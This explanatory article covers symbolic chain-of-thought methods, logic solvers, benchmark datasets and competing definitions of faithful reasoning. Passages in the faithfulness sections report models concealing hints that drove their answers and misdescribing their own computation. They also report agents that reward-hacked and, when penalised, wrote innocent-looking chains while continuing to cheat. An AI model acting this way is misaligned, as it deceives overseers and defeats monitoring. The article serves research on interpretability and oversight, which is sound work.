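# Symbolic chain-of-thought and the faithfulness of language-model reasoning

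## What are a chain of thought, a formal proof and a solver?

Symbolic chain-of-thought is a way of getting a language model to reason in formal notation. The model translates a problem from English into logical formulas, or something close to them, and then writes out the deductions itself, line by line, instead of passing the formulas to a separate program. Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* and introduced one well-known form of it, SymbCoT. Their main claim is that a model reasoning this way keeps closer to the problem and to the rules of logic than one reasoning in ordinary prose.

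### Writing the working before the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it uses the input and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. Earlier text can therefore influence what the model writes later.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, usually a series of reasoning steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such text by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, eight for most arithmetic problems. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote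 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, including the working raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 18 to 57 percent. Small models gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simply telling a model to think step by step, without worked examples, can also prompt it to write a chain of thought. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before the visible reply without being asked.

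Wei and colleagues tested what the chain contributes by varying it. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, as long as the equation the problem called for. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than asking for the answer outright, so the benefit seems to come from writing actual steps before the answer, and not just from extra computation or activating relevant knowledge. In a third variant, the model wrote only an equation, with no English. That helped with problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the wording was too hard to turn directly into an equation.

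These are results about averages, and they leave the individual case open. Write x for the input, T for the chain and A for the answer. The probability that the model produces both T and A is

P(T, A | x) = P(T | x) × P(A | x, T).

The chain T can affect the answer only through the second factor, which also contains x. The answer may depend on T, or it may depend directly on x and be unaffected by T. The formula is compatible with either. Wei and colleagues describe the chain as an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, and add that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

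### A small proof

Prose also makes it easy to skip a step without noticing. Xu and colleagues give an example from a golf tournament in which six players on the leaderboard were tied, one of them Belgian. Descampe is Belgian and on the leaderboard. GPT-4, reasoning in English, concluded that Descampe was in the tie, but this doesn't follow, because the leaderboard could include another Belgian.

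First-order logic is a formal language that makes such gaps easier to see. It has names for particular objects, variables such as x that stand for any object, and predicates that express properties and relations. For example, Hawk(x) means that x is a hawk. The connectives ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") form new formulas from existing ones. The quantifiers ∀x ("for all x") and ∃x ("there exists an x") indicate whether a formula holds for every object or for at least one.

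Xu and colleagues illustrate the kind of problem at issue with a puzzle about birds. A hawk never lands. Some birds are hawks. Is it true that all birds land? In symbols, the premises are

- ∀x (Hawk(x) → ¬Lands(x))
- ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Hawk(x))

and the statement to judge is ∀x (Bird(x) → Lands(x)).

A formal proof is a sequence of lines in which each line is a premise, an assumption openly made, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. This puzzle needs few rules:

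1. The second premise says that at least one bird is a hawk. Call it c. Then Bird(c) ∧ Hawk(c). The rule is *existential instantiation*, and it comes with a restriction: c must be a new name, about which the proof has assumed nothing else.
2. An "and" formula yields each of its halves, so Bird(c) and Hawk(c).
3. The first premise covers everything, c included, so Hawk(c) → ¬Lands(c). Since Hawk(c) holds, ¬Lands(c) follows. This is *modus ponens*: from "if A then B" and A, conclude B.
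4. Now assume, for the sake of argument, that all birds land. Then Bird(c) → Lands(c).
5. But c does not land, so c is not a bird: ¬Bird(c). This is *modus tollens*: from "if A then B" and not-B, conclude not-A.
6. Line 2 has Bird(c). The assumption has led to a contradiction, so it is false that all birds land.

The golf argument violates the restriction in the first step. From "someone in the tie is Belgian", we may introduce a new name for that person, but we may not use "Descampe", because that name already belongs to somebody.

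Here, a statement is True if the premises entail it, meaning that it holds in every situation where all the premises hold. It is False if the premises entail its negation, and Unknown if they entail neither. Without the premise that some birds are hawks, the answer would change from False to Unknown, because the remaining premise is compatible with a world where every bird lands and no bird is a hawk. The proof is valid even though its first premise is untrue, since real hawks do land.

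A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the lines it relies on are true. A valid step can therefore reach a false conclusion if it relies on a false line. A chain with an invalid step can also end in a true conclusion, which causes more trouble. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, give an example about a cat named Fae. The chain starts from the fact that Fae is a cat and correctly infers that Fae is a carnivore, since all cats are. It then asserts that every carnivore is a cat and concludes that Fae is a cat. The conclusion is true because the puzzle states it at the outset, but the claim that every carnivore is a cat doesn't follow from anything before it. Grading only the final line would give this chain full credit. Such chains occur in practice, though how often depends on the model and the task. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that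 had reached the right answer on GSM8K, they found two that had done so by coincidence.

### What a solver does

A solver is a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules. Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, first rewrites the formulas as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". The hawk premises become

¬Hawk(x) ∨ ¬Lands(x),  Bird(c),  Hawk(c)

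and the statement that all birds land becomes ¬Bird(x) ∨ Lands(x). The program then looks for pairs of clauses where one contains a formula and the other its negation, cancels the two and keeps what is left, a procedure known as resolution. Hawk(c) against the first clause leaves ¬Lands(c). Bird(c) against the statement leaves Lands(c). Those two cancel to nothing, which is a contradiction, and the statement is False. To test for True, one adds the negation of the statement instead and searches again. If neither search can produce a contradiction, the answer is Unknown.

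In *LOGIC-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a language model translates the problem and one of four solvers, each suited to a different kind of problem, does the reasoning. Besides Prover9, they used Pyke, which applies if-then rules to facts; python-constraint, which searches for values that meet a list of conditions; and Z3, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold together. Pan and colleagues claim that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. Prover9 cannot apply modus ponens wrongly unless its code has a bug. But it has no access to the English, so if a formula misstates the problem, Prover9 will still reason validly from that formula.

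Symbolic chain-of-thought does not guarantee that each step follows from the earlier ones. A language model that writes "by modus tollens" is producing likely text, and nothing in the mechanism checks the inference. A sample solution in the appendix of Xu and colleagues' paper contains an invalid step. Its premises say that rabbits are cute, that every animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel, that squirrels are skittish, that nothing skittish is still, and that something called Rock is still. The task is to judge the statement "If Rock is cute and still, then Rock is a turtle and skittish." The solution correctly shows that Rock is not skittish, which makes the second half of the statement false, but then gives the answer False for the whole statement. That would follow only if the first half were true, and the formulas don't establish that Rock is cute. If Rock were an animal, it would have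 to be a rabbit and therefore cute, but nothing in the formulas makes it an animal. The right answer from those formulas is Unknown, and a prover given them could not have returned False.

The specimen still looks like a proof because it numbers its steps and cites a rule for most of them. However, it cites existential instantiation for a premise that contains no "there exists", so the rule doesn't apply.

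Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models …*, examined failures on artificial problems of up to 17 steps. Models reasoning in prose mostly failed by drawing bad inferences or misreading premises, and less often by inventing facts. Models with a solver also became less accurate as problems grew longer, but their errors came from translating the problem for the solver. For instance, a model might define a predicate one way and use it another.

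Using a solver limits the risk of error to the translation. If the model does the deduction itself, it can also make a mistake in any line, but it can refer to the original English as it reasons and make up for something its formulas left out.

### Five test sets

Most of the experiments on symbolic reasoning use the same five collections of problems, often in the selections that Pan and colleagues made.

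PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, is a set of machine-generated questions that can be answered by applying only modus ponens, several times. The usual selection has 500 true-or-false questions of five steps each. The questions use invented categories, such as "every jompus is a wumpus", so that knowledge of real animals cannot help a model answer them.

ProofWriter (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) is also a synthetic dataset, with facts and rules in simple English. For example, given that Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet, is Charlie quiet? The dataset has two versions. One makes the closed-world assumption, so any statement that cannot be proved counts as false. The other makes the open-world assumption, so such a statement may be Unknown. The usual selection of 600 questions follows the open-world assumption.

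People trained in logic wrote the stories in *FOLIO* by hand. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) paired every sentence with a first-order formula and used an inference engine to check that the labels agreed with the formulas. In one story, there are six kinds of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five kinds. It is True that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, False that he is an Eastern one, and Unknown whether Joey is a wild turkey. The annotators sometimes had to add premises that human readers would take for granted, such as that if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, the first is in the third. The test set has 204 questions.

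LogicalDeduction has 300 problems, each asking for the order of a few objects given some clues. For example, a problem might describe five books on a shelf, with clues such as "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book." These problems are most naturally written as constraints on positions rather than quantified formulas.

AR-LSAT is the hardest of the five. *AR-LSAT* (2021) takes its 2,046 questions from the analytical reasoning section of the American law school admission test from 1991 to 2016. Each question involves ordering, grouping or assigning people under a list of rules, and has five answer choices. About 230 of the questions form the test set. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes one about which children must share a locker. Fred, Marc, Daniel and Rachel have three lockers, with one or two children in each. Fred must share, and any shared locker must have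 one girl and one boy. Four children in three lockers means that only one locker is shared, so Fred must share it with Rachel, the only girl.

Some of these datasets are no longer useful for telling methods apart. Wang and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025, and all four scored above 96 percent on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction without a solver.

The standard score on all five is the share of right answers, which is a poor measure of the chain that precedes them. A model could answer correctly with a chain that misstates the puzzle, breaks a rule, or plays no part in producing the answer, and researchers have called each of these "unfaithful". Formulas make a chain easier to check, but do they also make it a true record of reasoning that respects the input?

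## What does it mean to call a chain of thought faithful?

A chain of thought can only be faithful to something, as a translation is faithful to its original. This could be the problem the model received, the rules of logic, or the process inside the model that produced the answer, and researchers often don't say which they mean.

### One word, three properties

A chain has translation fidelity if its formal statements mean exactly what the input means. People who turn mathematics into machine-checked proofs apply the same standard when they call a formalization faithful. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem somebody meant to prove.

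Step validity means that each written step follows from the premises and earlier steps by a rule of logic. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring chains, uses "intra-chain faithfulness" for a similar property that combines the logical dependence between steps with the correctness of their content.

A chain is causally faithful if the model produces its answer by way of the chain, so that relevant changes to the chain change the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt through the chain to the answer. A shortcut is a path from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain. In the notation of the previous section, testing for causal faithfulness means checking whether P(A | x, T) changes with T when x stays the same.

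Researchers in interpretability, who study how models arrive at their outputs, usually use "faithful" in the causal sense, but Xu and colleagues use it differently. When they graded SymbCoT's solutions, they called a solution faithful if the answer was right and the process logical, unfaithful if the answer was right but the process illogical, and false if the answer was wrong. SymbCoT also makes the model check its own work in two separate ways, comparing the formulas with the English and the deductions with the rules of logic. Neither the grading nor the checking tests whether the answer came from the chain.

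This omission would hardly matter in a system like that of Pan and colleagues, where the answer is whatever the solver returns, so the steps are both valid and causally faithful. When the model does the deduction itself, it can write valid steps and still get its answer another way, so valid steps may not be causally faithful.

Other authors move between the senses. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) first uses "unfaithful" for invented steps and logical inconsistencies, then discusses rationales that models produce after the prediction is fixed, as if this were the same problem. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a faithful chain as one that reflects the model's internal reasoning. Since nobody can observe that reasoning directly, two annotators looked for outward signs of unfaithfulness in more than 1,000 chains. The most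 common sign was a skipped step, at 24 percent. Skipped steps leave a proof incomplete, but they are weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

These choices affect the results. Shen and colleagues labeled the chain faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers, whereas Xu and colleagues would have classified all 393 as "false".

Some definitions deliberately combine the properties. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be both procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer. *RFEval* (2026) notes that no consensus definition exists and requires both a consistent stance throughout the output and causal influence. In *NSF-CoT*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) score each step on whether the context supports it, whether the facts the model relied on support it, and whether it helps to reach the answer, then merge the scores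 into one. We cannot tell from a low merged score what went wrong. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) list faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation, which seems the better practice.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The causal sense is older than chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized other researchers for confusing plausibility with faithfulness in explanations of neural language-processing systems generally. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible text, but the text may have nothing to do with how the model decided.

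They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, worse than one that looks wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contained no information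 about how the model reached its answers.

They also warn against assuming a method is transparent just because of its design. This applies to symbolic chains, since numbered formulas with a rule cited beside each one are very convincing whether or not the answer depends on them.

Step validity, however, is separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, the two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish. The argument about Descampe and the golf tournament is plausible but invalid, and a valid proof may be long and unconvincing to most readers. Unlike plausibility, validity doesn't depend on the audience, and a prover can settle it by logic. People can therefore grade validity, as long as they don't present the result as a measurement of what happened inside the model.

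Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, which might differ between tasks or inputs. In a chain of thought, faithfulness can also differ between steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most tests evaluate a model or a whole response rather than the role of particular steps.

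### Four chains about hawks

None of the three properties follows from the other two. To prove this, it is enough to find one chain for each property that lacks it but has the other two. A fourth chain with all three shows that they are compatible. All four chains can come from the hawk puzzle in the previous section. Its premises are that a hawk never lands and that some birds are hawks, and the statement that all birds land is False. A chain's text doesn't show how the model would respond if the chain were changed, so the examples stipulate the response.

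1. The model translates "some birds are hawks" as ∀x (Hawk(x) → Bird(x)), or "every hawk is a bird". It then observes that its two formulas hold in a world with no hawks where every bird lands, and also in a world with one hawk, a bird that never lands. The statement is true in one world and false in the other, so the model answers Unknown. Each step is valid, and the answer comes from the chain: given the correct formula and the proof that goes with it, the model would have answered False. Only the translation is wrong.

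2. The model translates both premises correctly. From ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Hawk(x)) it infers ∀x (Bird(x) → Hawk(x)), that all birds are hawks. Hawks never land, so no bird lands, and since there is at least one bird, it is False that all birds land. The answer is right and depends on the chain, but the step from "some" to "all" is invalid. The same reasoning would lead the model to judge "No birds land" True, when the correct answer is Unknown.

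3. The model translates correctly and writes out the valid six-line proof. However, its computation had already fixed the answer when it processed the word "never", which usually accompanied the answer False in its training puzzles. If someone replaces the proof with a chain that ends in Unknown, the model still answers False.

4. A different model writes the same proof, and its answer depends on it. If someone replaces the proof with a chain that ends in Unknown, this model answers Unknown.

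The two models that write the six-line proof may produce exactly the same text. Causal faithfulness therefore depends on how a model uses its chain on a given occasion, and neither a careful reader nor a theorem prover can establish it from the text alone. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) similarly notes that even a chain that matches the correct working may be an explanation after the fact. By contrast, someone who knows logic and English can check translation fidelity and step validity from the text without knowing anything about language models.

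*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that models can, in practice, reach right answers without writing valid chains. The experiments used iGSM, a set of school-style mathematics problems on which validity can be checked exactly. Some models were trained on chains swapped between unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid chain, but they correctly answered 82 percent of problems that resembled those in training. They may still have done useful reasoning internally, and the experiments did not measure whether the chains recorded the computation behind the answers.

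### The case against chains as explanations

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. By an explanation, they mean an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. They set four conditions for a chain to be a faithful one:

- Its steps are causally relevant. If we can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, that step does not belong in the explanation.
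- The conclusion causally depends on the reasoning, and not on some unstated motive.
- It is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- It is sound by the standards of correct reasoning.

In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Barez and colleagues defined a faithful chain as one that is both procedurally correct and true to the model's decision process. The 2026 version says that soundness, the last condition, is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but still describes the four conditions as jointly necessary. Not requiring soundness seems right, because if a mistake produces the model's answer, an accurate explanation has to include it.

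The argument that a chain is not sufficient starts from the premise that a trustworthy explanation must include the causes that affected the answer. Experimenters can add a cause to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and confirm that it changes the model's answer. Models often then write a chain that doesn't mention the hint, so someone reading only the chain could not know that the hint mattered. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. In a larger set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

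They also offer a reason to expect this. A language model computes many things in parallel and may reach the same result by several routes, while a chain is a single sequence of sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 partly by something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, but when asked how it had found the answer, it said it had carried digits, the way children learn at school. This is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave the description afterwards and did not use it to find the answer.

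Barez and colleagues give much less argument for their claim that a chain is not *necessary*. It presumably rests on the idea that we can explain a model by examining its activations instead. This is possible in principle, but they describe the current tools as expensive, hard to scale and difficult even for experts to interpret.

They complain that, in practice, researchers rely on chains anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and it labeled 217 as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain accurately describes the model's computation. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers.

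The argument establishes that a chain alone does not guarantee an explanation, but not that most chains play no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its written steps to solve hard tasks. One could object that people rationalise too, and we still accept their explanations. They reply that people in critical professions face cross-examination against documents and other evidence, that training can push a model to hide what drives its behaviour, and that we may inspect a model's activations in a way we may not inspect a person's brain. These are good reasons to want causal faithfulness when we are asking about the model, though often we are asking only about the answer.

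### What a proof is good for

A valid proof is useful even if the model did not find its answer that way. Mathematicians seldom publish how they discovered a theorem, and nobody thinks their proofs are worse for it. Barez and colleagues consider a medical version of this reply, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it from textbook knowledge. The justification still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. They object that it may also encourage too much trust, and may hide systematic errors that someone could find only by examining the real computation.

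The reply is stronger for logic puzzles than for medicine, because a formal proof has to state every premise it uses, while a medical justification can omit a relevant fact about the patient. If the formulas match the puzzle, every step is valid and the answer is the last line, then the answer is right, whether or not the chain is causally faithful. *VeriCoT* translates each step of a chain into first-order logic so that a solver can test its validity, and lists the premises in ordinary language so that people can check what the argument rests on.

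The properties that matter for checking an answer are therefore translation fidelity and step validity. Both are needed, because the mistranslated hawk puzzle would pass any test of its deductions.

Correcting an answer only sometimes requires a causally faithful chain. A person who finds a bad formula or an invalid step can repair the proof by hand and get the right answer. But to repair the chain and have the model continue from it, or to find out what to change in the model, the chain has to be causally faithful. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain reports no obstacles. Engineers who believed the chain would look for the wrong fault.

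We need causal faithfulness to predict what a model will do next, and validity hardly matters. If we delete the premise that some birds are hawks, the six-line proof would lead us to expect the answer Unknown, but the model that reacts to the word "never" will still answer False. The model that wrongly infers "all" from "some" is easy to predict if its answers depend on that inference, because its chain then explains its answers despite the bad logic.

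Oversight also depends on a causal connection, but it doesn't require a complete account. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct benefits if the chain reveals *some* of what the model is about to do, even if it leaves out much of the computation. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which chains showed that agents were cheating to obtain reward during training. When the developers penalized chains that revealed cheating, the models learned to write innocent-looking chains and continued to cheat. Checking the logic of those chains would not have caught them, because a plan to cheat and the harmless argument written in its place can both be valid.

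## How does a model reason in symbols without a solver?

Without a solver, a language model has to write the formulas, the deductions and any checks itself. In SymbCoT, Xu and colleagues had the model do these jobs one after another, each with its own prompt. Researchers have since tried doing them all in a single reply, and leaving part of the problem in English.

One reason to drop the solver is that small syntax errors can stop it. A theorem prover cannot run on a formula with a missing bracket, but a language model can usually work out what the formula means. In their survey of trustworthy reasoning, Wang and colleagues give this as the motive for SymbCoT and two similar systems, FLARE and CoMAT. Xu and colleagues also wanted the model to reason with the English in view, because formulas often lose context and implied meaning.

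### Four roles for one model

Given premises P = {p₁, …, pₙ} and a statement S, the model must decide whether S is True, False or Unknown. It does this in four roles, which Xu and colleagues call the Translator, Planner, Solver and Verifier. The Solver is the language model following a prompt, not a program like Prover9.

| Role | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | P, S | formulas P′ and S′ |
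| Planner | Pc, Sc | a plan I = {i₁, …, iₘ} |
| Solver | Pc, Sc, I | deductions D = {d₁, …, dₗ} and a conclusion C |
| Verifier | Pc, Sc, D, C | corrections, if any, and a verified answer |

Pc is the list of premises, with each English sentence next to its formula, and Sc is the statement, also written both ways. The English therefore stays available after the translation.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the process with a puzzle about cartoon characters. If a character is yellow, it is from the Simpsons, and if it is from the Simpsons, children love it. The model must judge the statement "Ben is ugly or yellow". As Translator, it writes ∀x (Yellow(x) → Simpsons(x)), ∀x (Simpsons(x) → Loved(x)) and Yellow(ben) ∨ Ugly(ben). As Planner, it lists the steps to take, first finding the premises about Ben and then those about being yellow or ugly. As Solver, it follows the plan and names a rule of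 inference for each step. It derives Yellow(ben) → Simpsons(ben) and Simpsons(ben) → Loved(ben) and, using further premises that the paper leaves out, concludes that the statement is False.

As the Verifier, the model first compares each formula with its English sentence, a step Xu and colleagues write as Vtrans = Verify(P → P′, S → S′). If a formula doesn't match, the model replaces it, giving P′refined or S′refined. It then checks the derivation D for invalid steps. If it finds one, it writes a corrected derivation, Drefined, which leads to a new answer, Crefined. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

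In the code repository for *SymbCoT* (2024), Xu and colleagues put the Verifier, which checks the translation, in a separate script that runs after the one for the other three roles. By then, a wrong formula may already have affected the plan and every deduction. The procedure never returns to the Planner, so the Verifier has to repair the formula and redo the reasoning.

On the SymbCoT project page (2024), Xu and colleagues state that all the modules are prompts to the same model, so the Verifier adds no new knowledge. A new prompt could still help, because it gives the model a finished chain and instructions to look for faults, and checking a step is often easier than finding it. But a model that mistranslates a sentence may well make the same mistake when checking the translation.

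The Planner has a similar limitation. The method mainly helps the model take valid steps once it has found a route to the answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make the model better at finding that route.

Using four roles also makes the output long. On FOLIO, the model wrote an average of 145 tokens as Translator, 313 as Planner, 330 as Solver and 334 as Verifier. On AR-LSAT, the total across the four roles was about 2,300.

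For puzzles about ordering and assignment, the model writes constraints instead of quantified formulas. In one example, three vehicles are at a car show, the station wagon is the oldest, and the minivan is newer than the convertible. As Translator, the model gives each vehicle a position from 1 (oldest) to 3 (newest), then writes station_wagon == 1, minivan > convertible, and a condition that all three positions differ. The only arrangement that satisfies these constraints puts the convertible in position 2 and the minivan in position 3. The translation isn't always complete. In the AR-LSAT example, several constraints stay in English, such as the rule that each locker holds one or two children.

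### The golf problem in full

The earlier golf example, an invalid argument in prose, shows what Xu and colleagues hope to gain from formulas. The question is whether Descampe, a Belgian on the leaderboard of the 1992 du Maurier Classic, was in a six-way tie that included someone from Belgium. With ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 repeats the premises and then concludes that Descampe was in the tie, which Xu and colleagues call an overgeneralization.

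In SymbCoT, the premises become

- ∃x (Tie(x, sixWay) ∧ From(x, Belgium))
- From(Descampe, Belgium) ∧ Leaderboard(Descampe, 1992DuMaurierClassic)

and S′ is Tie(Descampe, sixWay). The model cites two rules, existential instantiation and conjunction elimination, which takes an "and" formula apart. Existential instantiation lets us give the unnamed Belgian a new name, c. Taking the formulas apart then yields four facts:

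1. Tie(c, sixWay)
2. From(c, Belgium)
3. From(Descampe, Belgium)
4. Leaderboard(Descampe, 1992DuMaurierClassic)

To derive Tie(Descampe, sixWay), we would need to know that Descampe is c, or have another premise that puts Descampe in the tie. We have neither, only that c and Descampe are both Belgian, which doesn't show that they are the same person.

Failing to find a proof does not justify the answer Unknown, because we might have missed one. We can justify it by describing two situations in which both formulas are true. In one, Descampe is the only Belgian among the six tied players, so S′ is true. In the other, a different Belgian is among the six and Descampe is lower down the leaderboard, so S′ is false. The premises therefore entail neither S′ nor its negation.

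The translation isn't perfect. "One person" could mean exactly one, whereas ∃x means at least one, and the formulas omit the fact that the tie was on the leaderboard. Neither difference affects the answer here, because the two situations remain possible even if we restore both details.

SymbCoT gives the right answer, but its reason is too strict. The model writes that the step to Tie(Descampe, sixWay) "requires a premise directly stating Descampe's involvement", but the conclusion could also follow indirectly. If the premises had stated that everyone in the tie was on the leaderboard and that Descampe was the only Belgian on it, it would follow that Descampe was in the tie.

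It is also unclear how much the formulas helped. The symbol ∃ makes it obvious that the first premise doesn't name anyone, but the prompts for FOLIO also contain a worked example with the same logical form. Its premises are that some musicians love music and that Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, is a musician. The example asks whether Venhoda loved music and gives the answer Unknown. The golf problem appears to come from FOLIO, so the model had probably seen the solution to a very similar problem in its prompt.

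### Unknown is the hard answer

The mistake of treating "not directly stated" as "does not follow" is harmless in the golf problem, but it produces a wrong answer in the same paper's worked example for ProofWriter, which asks whether Anne is white. In the sample output, the Solver infers that Anne is red because she is quiet, but eventually concludes that it cannot "directly infer" that she is white and answers Unknown.

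The right answer is True, and the proof uses only rules that appear in the problem:

1. Anne is quiet, and if Anne is quiet then Anne is red. So Anne is red.
2. All red people are young, so Anne is young.
3. Young people are furry, so Anne is furry.
4. Anyone furry and quiet is white, so Anne is white.

The sample Verifier output that follows catches a misspelled predicate, "Quite" for "Quiet", and a variable that should have been Anne's name. It then confirms the answer, Unknown. Xu and colleagues intended these samples to show the model how to play the two roles, so here the samples teach it to stop too soon and approve the result.

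In general, a model needs only one valid derivation to answer True or False, but to answer Unknown it needs some assurance that no derivation exists in either direction. A prover can sometimes provide this by searching until there is nothing left to derive, and we could also provide it by describing two situations, as with the golf tournament. SymbCoT requires neither, so the model can write "unknown" whenever its plan runs out.

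### One pass and a growing list of facts

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) replaces the four prompts with one. Its method, Symbolic-Aided CoT, uses symbols mainly to organize the reasoning and leaves the sentences in English, so the model never writes a quantifier.

Before the model receives the problem, ordinary software splits it into sentences and labels them Rule1, Rule2 and so on, including sentences that are plain facts. The prompt introduces F as a function that infers new premises from facts and rules, and gives solved examples in a fixed format, which the model imitates. The model keeps a list of what it has established, called KB for "knowledge base", and repeatedly chooses a rule that fits something in the list, infers a new fact and adds that fact to the list. When the list contains the facts it needs, the model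 writes a line beginning with "Validate", which compares the question with the list and gives the answer.

In one ProofWriter problem, Erin is red, and the question is whether it is true that Erin is not quiet. Shortened and tidied up, the chain looks like this:

```
KB = {Erin is red}
F(KB(Erin is red), Rule9)  => Erin is rough
F(KB(Erin is red), Rule14) => Erin is big
F(KB(Erin is big), Rule12) => Erin is quiet
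Validate(Question = Erin is not quiet, KB(Erin is quiet)) = False
```

Rule9 is that red things are rough, Rule14 is that red things are big, and Rule12 is that big things are quiet. The same model, Qwen3-8B, got this problem wrong with an ordinary chain of thought because it made up a rule that rough things are not quiet. An invented rule is harder to use in the symbolic format because each inference has to cite a numbered sentence.

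The list also helps prevent loops. The problem contains a rule that rough things are red, so a model could go from red to rough and back to red indefinitely. In Symbolic-Aided CoT, the model notes that "Erin is red" is already in the list and doesn't add it again. The examples also demonstrate breadth-first search, in which the model considers everything it can infer from the current facts before following any one line further. If the model does this until no new facts appear, it has good grounds for answering Uncertain, this method's word for Unknown. That is an improvement on SymbCoT's open-ended plan, although no program confirms that the search is complete.

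The model's chain no longer shows each rule's logical structure. In another problem from Nguyen and colleagues, Erin is nice, and Rule14 is "If someone is quiet then they are nice." The model wrote that applying Rule14 to "Erin is nice" gives "Erin is quiet", which reverses the rule. It then answered False to "Erin is not quiet", when the right answer was Uncertain. The line has the same form as a correct one, so a reader has to look up Rule14 to see the mistake. If the chain had included Quiet(x) → Nice(x), the rule's direction would have been visible, though the model could still have ignored it.

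### Translating only the clear sentences

In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) returned to first-order logic. Their method, Hypothesis-driven Backward Logical Reasoning (HBLR), translates only the sentences that pass two tests, because they reasoned that a wrong formula does more harm than a sentence left in English.

The first test applies fixed rules about sentence structure. A sentence passes if it has a clear predicate and arguments, contains words such as "if", "and" or "or", or matches a standard logical form. The model then translates it into a formula. In the second test, the model compares the formula with the sentence and keeps the formula only if the two clearly mean the same thing. Otherwise it keeps the English. Li and colleagues call this selection "confidence-aware", but the confidence is based on passing these tests, not on a probability.

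With GPT-4, about 16 percent of the input stayed in English on average. The share was 37 percent on AR-LSAT and under 3 percent on LogicalDeduction, whose clues are much more regular.

They illustrate the method with three premises about an umbrella:

- If it might rain on a given day and I need to go out, I will take an umbrella. This becomes ∀d (WillRain(d) ∧ GoingOut(d) → TakeUmbrella(d)).
- The forecast predicts a high probability of rain. This stays in English, as "Based on the weather forecast, it might rain."
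- I have to go to the office today. This becomes GoingOut(Today).

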